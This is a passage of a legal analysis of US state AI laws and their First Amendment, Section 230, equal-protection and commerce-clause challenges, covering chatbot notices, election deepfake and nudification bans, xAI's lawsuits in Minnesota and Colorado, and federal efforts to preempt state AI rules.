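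California's notice is harder to defend when the chatbot is free. Martínez rejected the idea that a service becomes commercial because users give it their attention and data in return, and a chatbot company could use the same reasoning. But the notice concerns the basic nature of the service, so it is closer to a product description than Colorado's health information was. The looser definition of commercial speech in *Stolfi*, which binds trial judges in California, also helps the state.

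The reminder to take a break is advice, and it implies that long sessions are bad for children. It is mild enough that a judge may uphold it, but it resembles Colorado's notices more than the statement "you are talking to an AI" does. The suitability disclosure is more vulnerable to a challenge. The words "may" and "some" make it almost impossible to disprove, but it still requires a company to cast doubt on its product's safety for children. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to compelled opinions about harm to children, and a challenger would probably start with that case. California could make the disclosure easier to defend by replacing it with a fact, such as the minimum age in the operator's own terms of service.

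The suicide protocol is partly a notice and partly a restriction on what the chatbot may generate. A company that publishes its existing protocol or counts referrals is reporting what it does. Referring a user to a crisis line resembles the *NIFLA* notice in that it advertises someone else's service, but crisis lines are not controversial in the way abortion is. If other courts follow Caproni and treat software's recommendations as speech, a company could argue that the duty to prevent harmful outputs restricts speech, although preventing a child's suicide is about as strong an interest as a state can offer. California added to these duties in September 2026 with a law requiring AI companies to adopt guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

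Exemptions could also let challengers raise the "curiously narrow" objection from *NIFLA*. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products. Rakoff was untroubled by New York's exemptions because *Zauderer* lets a state address only part of a problem, but that reasoning would be less persuasive if a state exempted the most popular chatbots and required notices only from their smaller competitors.

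No company or trade group appears to have challenged SB 243 in court as of early December 2026. NetChoice, which has sued over social media laws in more than a dozen states, labels none of the lawsuits on its list as a challenge to a chatbot law. One reason may be that SB 243 lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and an order against the attorney general would not necessarily stop those suits. The first ruling on the law's notices could therefore come in a user's lawsuit, with the company raising the First Amendment as a defense.

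## Bans and labels on AI-made images: election deepfakes and nudification

Several states have banned some AI-made images and videos, required labels on others, and made companies liable for what users create with their tools. Courts review these laws mainly as restrictions on speech. California and Montana have lost cases over election deepfakes, while federal courts in Minnesota have so far ruled on timing and left the constitutional questions open.

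### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which a cloned voice made her call herself a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

In the 120 days before an election, AB 2839 banned anyone from distributing, with malice, "materially deceptive" content about a candidate, such as deepfakes. Malice meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was lawful only with a label disclosing the manipulation. On a video, the label had to stay up throughout, in type at least as large as any other text on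 screen. The candidate could sue, and so could people who received the content.

Judge John Mendez preliminarily blocked almost all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He applied strict scrutiny and called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He accepted that California had a real interest in fair elections, but reasoned that defamation, privacy and copyright law already covered much of the harm and that people could answer a false video with true speech. The required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video and drowned out the joke, so Mendez thought the requirement would fail even under a more lenient test. He left in force only a rule requiring a spoken disclosure in audio-only messages.

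In August 2025 the trial judge ruled for the challengers on the merits, holding that AB 2839 violates the First Amendment. It is one of the few laws in this field that can accurately be called "struck down", although a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

AB 2839 failed in court despite its malice requirement. Defamation cases can also involve malice, but a defamation plaintiff must show a false statement of fact that damaged their own reputation as well. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let people sue even if their own reputation was not at stake. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most of the justices declined to treat falsity alone as removing First Amendment protection.

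### Section 230 and the duty to remove posts

The second law, AB 2655, required online platforms with at least a million California users to remove deceptive election content after a user reported it, or in some cases to label it. X Corp. and the video site Rumble joined the litigation, and in August 2025 Mendez ruled for them under Section 230 without deciding their speech claim.

Section 230, passed in 1996, provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also overrides inconsistent state law. Deciding whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's decision, so a state that penalizes a platform for leaving the post up treats it as the publisher. AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a label, but this made no difference because the problem was that the law targeted platforms.

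Section 230 preemption does not cover a company's own failure to disclose something, so Judge Shubb rejected X's Section 230 claim against California's content-moderation reporting requirement in 2023, though X later won on free-speech grounds. By the same reasoning, Section 230 should be of little use against a duty to publish a safety framework.

It also protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. An image generator produces the picture, even though the user supplies a prompt and perhaps a photograph. A company could argue that the user is the creator, but that would weaken any claim that the picture is the company's own speech. xAI's suit over Minnesota's nudification ban relies on the First Amendment alone, according to the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

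### Minnesota's election law

Kohls also challenged a 2023 Minnesota law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent close to an election, if the sharer knows or recklessly ignores that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, from January 2025, found that Kohls lacked standing. Under Minnesota's law, a deepfake must be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and Kohls labels his videos as parody, so he faced no real threat of prosecution. California's definition also required content to look authentic, but the state required satirists to add a label, so Kohls's videos clearly fell within the law.

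The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, affirmed the denial of Franson's injunction request on February 9, 2026, because she had standing but had waited too long. She had asked for the injunction 16 months after the law passed, and Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Chief Judge Steven Colloton's view that this undercut the usual "sense of urgency". Her lawyers said they wanted guidance on the constitutional claims. The judges answered that their court "does not sit to dispense guidance" that a case does not need (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

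Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing the law, but no appeals court has found it valid. X Corp. challenged the law in a separate suit in April 2025 and added a Section 230 claim similar to the one that succeeded in California.

### Why Montana's order protects only the plaintiffs

Montana required a disclosure on deepfake campaign material, and a political action committee run by a former state lawmaker was accused of breaking the rule over a campaign mailer. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on First Amendment grounds (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The order stops Montana from enforcing the law against the former lawmaker and his committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes'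 in campaign ads*, expected voters to see more AI in advertisements as a result.

The order is likely narrow because of *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a birthright citizenship case. The Supreme Court held in that case that federal courts probably lack the power to issue "universal" injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. A judge may give each plaintiff complete relief, but usually no more. The reasoning is based on the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789, so it also applies to suits against state laws.

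Another Montana campaign that mails a deepfake must still add the disclosure. It could sue and cite Watters's decision, with a good chance of the same result, but her ruling does not bind other judges.

This limit affects AI companies less than political campaigners, because a few large developers can each afford to sue, and a trade association can seek relief for all its members. It could still leave competitors under different rules in the same state if one developer holds an injunction while its rivals continue to comply.

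### What Minnesota's nudification ban requires

Minnesota's ban on "nudification", in force since August 1, 2026, regulates the tool. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let people use it to nudify an image. The statute, which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes, defines that as altering or generating an image so that it:

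- depicts an intimate part that does not appear in an original image of an identifiable person; and
- is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law exempts work in which a human creator applies substantial "individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment", such as manual editing in Photoshop. Penalties run up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, and victims can sue. The state does not have to show that the company knew about the image or intended it.

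Legislators passed the ban with one vote against, after hearing from three women whose photographs had been nudified by a man who made such images of more than 80 women. The state also relied on an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after it gained an editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

### xAI's case and the state's reply

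xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. It calls the law an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech and on "the tools of visual expression". TechSpot reports its calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 covered images could owe $50 billion. xAI says that its own rules already forbid nudifying real people, and it has sued users who evade its filters.

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on August 18. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes the filing as support for xAI's challenge, though the department took no position on the injunction. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The main federal comparison is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly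 publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Act does not penalize a company simply because its tool can make such images.

Minnesota answers that its nudification ban regulates conduct because it targets what a tool can do. It compares the ban to federal rules against software that breaks copyright locks. A federal appeals court treated those rules as regulating conduct. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge can identify a lock-breaking program without looking at the film it unlocks, but has to examine what a picture shows to apply the nudification ban. That makes the ban look content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws.

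The state has a better argument under *Moody*, which requires anyone challenging a law on its face to compare the law's valid and invalid applications. Minnesota points out that xAI itself reported 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the national child-protection clearinghouse and 244 arrests in 2026, but gave no comparable figures for lawful images. xAI could respond that, by the state's own numbers, fewer than 1% of the estimated 3 million images appeared to show children. Its case would then depend mostly on how many of the rest involved consenting adults, satire or ordinary swimwear.

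### What the refusals decided

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI three times, and none of the refusals decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

- **July 31, temporary restraining order.** Frank's *Order* (2026) is two pages long and rests on delay alone. xAI had moved nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.
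- **September 4, preliminary injunction.** Frank again treated the delay as strong evidence against irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state, as Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) shows in its quotations from the ruling. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News (2026).
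- **By September 9, injunction during the appeal.** Frank stood by the same grounds, Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports.

In most speech cases, a plaintiff who is likely to win can easily show irreparable harm, but the Eighth Circuit has become stricter. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), which Minnesota cited, it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed harm from the First Amendment claim instead of examining the harm separately. That ruling gave Frank a sound basis for deciding the motion without reaching the merits.

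His use of the delay is easier to criticize, because xAI sued before the law took effect, while Franson waited until well after hers had passed. But the challengers to Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which had the same start date, sued within about a week of its signing or earlier. The first of them, the federal government, obtained a ruling in time.

The parties also disagreed about the burden of compliance. Grok's features had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). xAI could present that as proof that the law was suppressing speech, and the state as proof that the company could adapt. Minnesota argued that damages could compensate for any financial loss, but a private company generally cannot collect damages from a state in federal court.

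xAI appealed on September 4, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction while the appeal continues. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relies on CBS Minnesota. Judges weigh the likelihood of success at this stage too, so the order suggests that the panel took xAI's claims seriously. It does not show which claim, or whether the panel simply disagreed with Frank about the delay.

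The order may also protect only xAI. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, but xAI originally asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Minnesota can still enforce the law against the makers of other nudification apps.

### Why satire and fake nudes get different treatment

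Political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, and ridicule of politicians is an old form of it. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a parody ad in which the minister Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The ad was as humiliating as many fake images, but no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Judges also worry about officials deciding what is true about an election in which they or their allies are running. A candidate targeted by a false video can usually answer it in public.

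That answer does little for the victim of a fake nude, because the picture is humiliating even if no one believes it. One woman who testified in Minnesota said that when she goes out to dinner, she wonders who in the room has seen the images of her. Fake nudes of private people also add little to public debate.

Some of this material, including obscenity and child sexual abuse images made with real children, has no constitutional protection. The status of other intimate images is less settled. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing real intimate images without consent and upheld it, largely because the legislature had written it carefully. The attorney general's brief wrongly cites the case as if such images were unprotected.

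The Eighth Circuit took a similar route in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It upheld a charge against a man who had put a child's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to the child, finding that the federal law survived strict scrutiny in his case. Together these cases suggest that a state can punish people who share fake sexual images of real people, but they do not settle whether it can penalize the company whose software made an image that only the user has seen.

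### What critics call overbroad

The strongest objections come from people who accept that nudification is harmful. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the ACLU of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one, saying that it "does not strike that balance" between free speech and remedies for victims. Several of the critics' objections overlap with xAI's.

The law uses the Minnesota criminal code's definition of intimate parts, which includes the groin, buttocks and inner thigh. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who noted that Grok would break the law if she asked it to turn a photograph of her in a sundress into one of her in a bikini. Minnesota's brief largely concedes the point about swimwear, but argues that the law rightly covers images in which software puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo, because that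 person never chose to appear that way.

That explanation fits an unwilling subject, but the ban has no exception for consent. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one with a camera. Its better argument is that harm can begin as soon as the tool makes the image. A tool also cannot easily check whether the person in an uploaded photograph agreed. Even so, a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why the law offers no defense to a company that can prove consent.

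The state says that the realism requirement exempts satire. xAI's example is an image of the governors J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. Nobody would believe that the match took place, but the test under the statute is whether a viewer would believe that the exposed body belongs to the person. The brief also suggests making a shirtless caricature of a politician in Photoshop instead, which would be unnecessary if satire were fully exempt.

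### How the drafting changed the results

| Law | Who is liable | State of mind required | Satire | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes the content | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Lawful only with a large label | Trial court held it unconstitutional |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | None | Exempt | Trial court held it preempted |
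| Minnesota election law | Anyone who spreads the deepfake | Knowledge or recklessness, plus intent to affect an election or hurt a candidate | Outside the definition if viewers can tell | Injunction refused for delay |
| Minnesota law on sharing intimate images | The person who shares the image | Intentional sharing; knew or should have known there was no consent | Exceptions for journalism and other uses | State supreme court upheld it |
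| Minnesota nudification ban | Whoever owns or controls the tool | None | No express exemption | Enforcement paused for xAI's appeal |

A smaller label would have removed one of Mendez's objections in the California case, but Montana's loss shows that replacing a ban with a disclosure may not be enough when the speech is political. A state would have a better chance if it required a marker in every AI image, whatever its subject. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires large AI providers to embed hidden information about an image's origin. Such a rule does not single out political speech or put text over satire.

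Minnesota's election law has a stricter intent requirement than AB 2839, because prosecutors must prove purpose as well as knowledge. This narrows the law, but most political advertising would still meet the requirement, since people publish it to influence elections. The law's realism test probably protects satirists more than its intent requirement does, and it already prevented Kohls from challenging the law in court.

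The choice of defendant decided the AB 2655 case, and it may decide the nudification case. A user who uploads a classmate's photograph knows what they are doing, so a law can require proof of intent and lack of consent. Those requirements don't suit the company behind a general-purpose tool, which learns about most images only afterward, if at all. Minnesota dealt with this by holding companies liable without proof of fault. It could instead have covered tools designed or marketed for undressing people, and protected other companies that maintain reasonable filters and respond to reports. That rule would still cover apps advertised with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want", and xAI's example of sumo wrestlers would be a much weaker argument against it.

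## Colorado's discrimination law and the federal campaign against state AI rules

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, which made companies responsible for protecting people from AI systems that discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and the legislature replaced the law in May. No court ruled on whether the 2024 law was valid. The suit remains open and raises two questions that matter outside Colorado: whether training an AI model is a form of speech, and how far the federal government can go in removing state AI laws without an act of Congress.

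### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about a person's access to work, education, credit, housing, insurance, health care and similar services. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as the use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of traits such as age, race or disability. The definition excluded the use of AI systems to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

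Developers, and "deployers" that use the systems to make decisions, had to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact and tell consumers when a system played a part in a decision (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Developers had to give deployers documentation on training data and possible bias, post a summary of how they managed the risk, and report discrimination to the attorney general. A developer that met specified duties, including providing this documentation, was presumed to have taken reasonable care (Plural, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The state could rebut the presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

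Governor Jared Polis signed the law with stated reservations about a patchwork of state rules, and Attorney General Phil Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025. That month the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had convened published a proposed amendment, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026).

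### Replaced before any ruling

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, argued that the law compelled and restricted speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The United States asked to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day.

Also on April 24, the parties asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which has three important terms:

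- Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must file that motion within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.
- The pause also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the 2026 legislative session.

Chung reasoned that the pause would save money and harm nobody. It was not an injunction on the merits, and he did not say who was likely to win. Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording does not limit it to one company.

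Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The lawsuit probably added pressure, but the state had been trying to rewrite the 2024 law for two years.

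The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the exemption for diversity efforts. Developers must give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limits. Deployers must tell consumers that they use the system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. If a decision violates existing state discrimination law, a court divides fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for.

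The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and on its face repeals the old provisions the same day. SB 24-205's start date was June 30, 2026, so its duties have arguably been in force since then, although Chung's order has kept the attorney general from enforcing them.

The docket shows no injunction motion as of November 16, 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser proposed rules in August, took comments until late October, and must adopt final rules before January 1. xAI has 28 days from their adoption to file the motion. The National Law Review calls many of xAI's claims moot because the duty at the center of the case is due to end. The pause ends only after a ruling on the injunction motion, so the parties will need a new order if xAI decides not to file.

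xAI may also have trouble showing that the new law affects it. SB 26-189 excludes chatbots that answer questions and generate content, provided that nobody markets or configures them for important decisions about people and a use policy forbids such uses. xAI could meet those conditions with a change to its terms, but it would have to give up some business. Its complaint describes human-resources staff using Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers using it to process applications.

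### Is training a model an act of expression?

xAI's main argument has four steps:

1. Building a model requires value judgments about which data to include, which answers to reward during training, what standing instructions to give the model and what it should refuse.
2. Those judgments are expression, like the design of a video game or the curation of a social media feed.
3. The model's answers are speech too, and users have a right to receive them.
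4. A duty to avoid discriminatory results forces the developer to change its judgments, and so its message.

If all four hold, strict scrutiny applies, and xAI would very likely win. The company says the law was too broad because it reached unintentional disparities, and too narrow because it exempted diversity efforts. It also says existing civil rights laws offer a less restrictive way to fight discrimination.

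The first step is largely correct as a description of how companies build chatbots. xAI gives the example of a developer in Oklahoma City who trains a model to prefer the local basketball star to Denver's. It also quotes instructions telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. But a model's behavior often reflects no judgment. The complaint describes a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Three answered "Walk", which xAI attributes to "eco-bias". More likely, they overlooked the need to bring the car, a mistake that expresses no view on the environment.

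xAI relies on *Moody*, the Supreme Court's ruling on social media curation, for the second step. The majority addressed platforms that enforce their own content standards, not feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes the expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts those are. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose creators cannot explain their decisions.

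Barrett's opinion does not bind lower courts, and it helps both sides. xAI can cite its written instructions and grading rubrics as human standards, which make Grok's approach to a political question look like the company's expression. But no one at xAI decides how Grok should rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job, and the company may be unable to explain the ranking.

xAI also cites *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), another case against Colorado. Lorie Smith, a website designer, wanted to make wedding websites but not for same-sex weddings. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create designs expressing a message she rejected. The facts were unusually favorable to her. Colorado had agreed that each site would be original, customized and expressive, and that Smith would serve gay clients on other projects. The Court also acknowledged that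 discrimination law validly covers a vast range of goods and services that express nothing. A résumé ranking that a customer requests looks more like one of those services than like a wedding website, and few people would take it as a statement of xAI's beliefs.

A trial court has dealt directly with the third step. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She cited Barrett's opinion and faulted the company for not explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech. But she let the company assert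 its users' right to receive speech, the argument xAI makes in its third step. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

*Garcia* therefore leaves the question open, and a court could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. In the New York rent case, Judge Caproni treated software's recommendations to landlords as commercial speech. xAI's best precedent on users' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail, even though the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. If readers' rights are enough, it does not matter whether a machine can be a speaker. That reasoning is persuasive when a user asks Grok about politics or medicine. It is much weaker when a bank rejects an applicant based on a score, since the applicant never asked for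 the score and may never see it.

The fourth step depends on what the law made developers do. xAI overstates the requirement when it says that every way of taking reasonable care meant altering the training data, the model's design or its fine-tuning. A developer could also warn customers about known weaknesses, forbid them to use a general chatbot in hiring, or sell a separate tool for hiring. The presumption of reasonable care rested largely on documentation, which suggests that Colorado did not expect every developer to retrain its models. xAI could fairly reply that the required documentation had to describe steps to reduce bias, and that a company with nothing to describe would look careless.

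### The reply that Colorado regulated decisions

Colorado never had to answer the complaint, but it would likely have argued that SB 24-205 regulated decisions about jobs and loans rather than speech. States have long banned discrimination in those areas, even when people carry it out in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a law against racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech.

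This defense works well for deployers, because a bank's loan refusal does not become protected speech when software recommends it. It is less complete for developers, because they do not make the decision. The closest comparison is a credit bureau, which sells information about people to lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated the accuracy and use of credit reports since 1970. The Supreme Court has treated a credit report as speech on a private matter, which gets reduced protection. A court could put an AI system's score for a loan applicant in the same category without deciding whether chatbot output is speech.

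The law also covered much more than scores, including AI-generated content "used as a basis" for an important decision. xAI's best example is a judge who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants listing their law schools and grades. That use probably fell within the definition, although it carries little risk of bias. A narrower law on tools sold for screening applicants would have given xAI less to attack. SB 26-189 moves in that direction by excluding summaries that do not score, rank or recommend people.

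Federal officials also argue that such laws make models give false answers. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump on AI, objected to requiring developers to change "truthful output". The objection is reasonable if a state requires a chatbot to misstate a fact. But a prediction that an applicant will do well is neither true nor false when the system makes it. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may accurately predict whom the previous managers would have chosen, and so repeat their prejudices. Reducing that effect does not require a false statement about anyone.

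xAI brought a separate claim against the law's disclosure duties. It would probably have done better against the duty to describe risks of algorithmic discrimination, a disputed concept that Colorado defined, than against the duty to describe training data. Most of that difficulty disappears under the new law. Its documentation goes to business customers as part of a sale, and its consumer notice resembles New York's pricing notice, because a deployer gives it only when it uses such a system.

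### The Justice Department's equal-protection claim

The federal government instead argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from denying people equal treatment under the law (Justice Department, 2026). It objected that the state made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and excused some deliberate discrimination meant to advance diversity.

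On the first point, the department argued that AI results will inevitably differ between groups, so companies would adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability. It said the law would therefore cause the discrimination it was meant to prevent. The same argument threatens parts of federal law. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read the main federal statute on job discrimination to cover some practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, and Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. In a 2015 housing case, the Court allowed similar claims but warned that liability based on statistics alone could push companies toward quotas and raise serious constitutional questions.

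Much would have depended on the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition. If it limited the law to effects that other statutes already prohibited, SB 24-205 mainly added a duty of care to existing rules. The department read the law more broadly, objecting that companies would have to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". Colorado's narrower reading was more natural, but the law gave companies little help in telling lawful differences from unlawful ones.

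The department's second point was harder for the state to answer. Colorado could say that excluding diversity efforts from a new law does not authorize them, since federal law still forbids most deliberate racial preferences in hiring. But in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a California measure because it encouraged private discrimination, and Colorado's exemption expressly favored one purpose. A court could have removed the exemption and kept the rest of the law, which is perhaps why the department attacked both parts.

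The department also had a procedural reason to choose an equal-protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, and Judge Domenico relied on that right when he let the government join. The right doesn't cover cases that raise only speech or commerce claims. The department filed only a statement of interest in xAI's Minnesota case, which rests on the First Amendment alone.

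### The executive order and the task force

President Trump had singled out Colorado's law four months before xAI sued. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, set a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. It suggested that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

The order directed several agencies to act:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The department announced it on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.
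- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by March 11 and consider withholding some broadband money from states that have them. It had published no list by late April, Cooper and colleagues note.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law displaces state rules that require changes to truthful outputs.
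- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called the Colorado filing the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. The filing's connection to the task force is uncertain because the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force. The complaint also left out interstate commerce, the first ground for challenging state laws listed in the department's memo creating the task force.

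In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already enacted the replacement by then.

### Interstate commerce after the pork case

According to the executive order, state laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. xAI made the same argument about SB 24-205, which protected any Colorado resident, wherever a company built or used the system. xAI is based in California and has no Colorado office. It also argued that the law's burdens on trade far outweighed any local benefit.

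*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened the first claim. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in cramped pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the ban mostly affects farms elsewhere. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid because it has practical effects in other states. The Court left some room to challenge laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state, but that exception does little to help xAI, which concedes in its complaint that Grok has many registered users in Colorado.

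The second claim, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), survived the pork case in a weakened form. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The producers still lost because Barrett, one of the five, agreed with two other justices that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits such as animal welfare. Six justices would still let courts weigh burdens against benefits in a suitable case. A developer therefore has a chance, but needs strong evidence of the law's costs.

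The evidence would have to show that a company cannot limit its compliance to one state. Retraining a model affects every user, so a law that actually required retraining would come close to setting a national rule. Filters, contract terms and regional settings, however, can apply to one state at a time. Grok's features had already changed in Minnesota while xAI was fighting the nudification ban, and other states could use that against the company. Fifty sets of paperwork would be expensive, but that would not make the states' rules contradictory, and no contradiction between them appears in xAI's Colorado suit.

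### What can displace a state AI law

An executive order instructs federal officials. The Constitution makes federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself supreme over state law, and a president's policy is none of these. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even to carry out an international court's judgment. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* concludes that state AI laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress displaces them.

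| Federal action | Effect on a state AI law |
|---|---|
| Executive order | None by itself |
| Agency policy statement | Signals how the agency will enforce federal law, but does not bind states or judges |
| Agency regulation | Displaces conflicting state rules if Congress gave the agency power over the subject |
| Act of Congress | Displaces state law as far as its text, or a conflict with it, extends |
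| Court ruling | Blocks enforcement, often only for the parties to the case |

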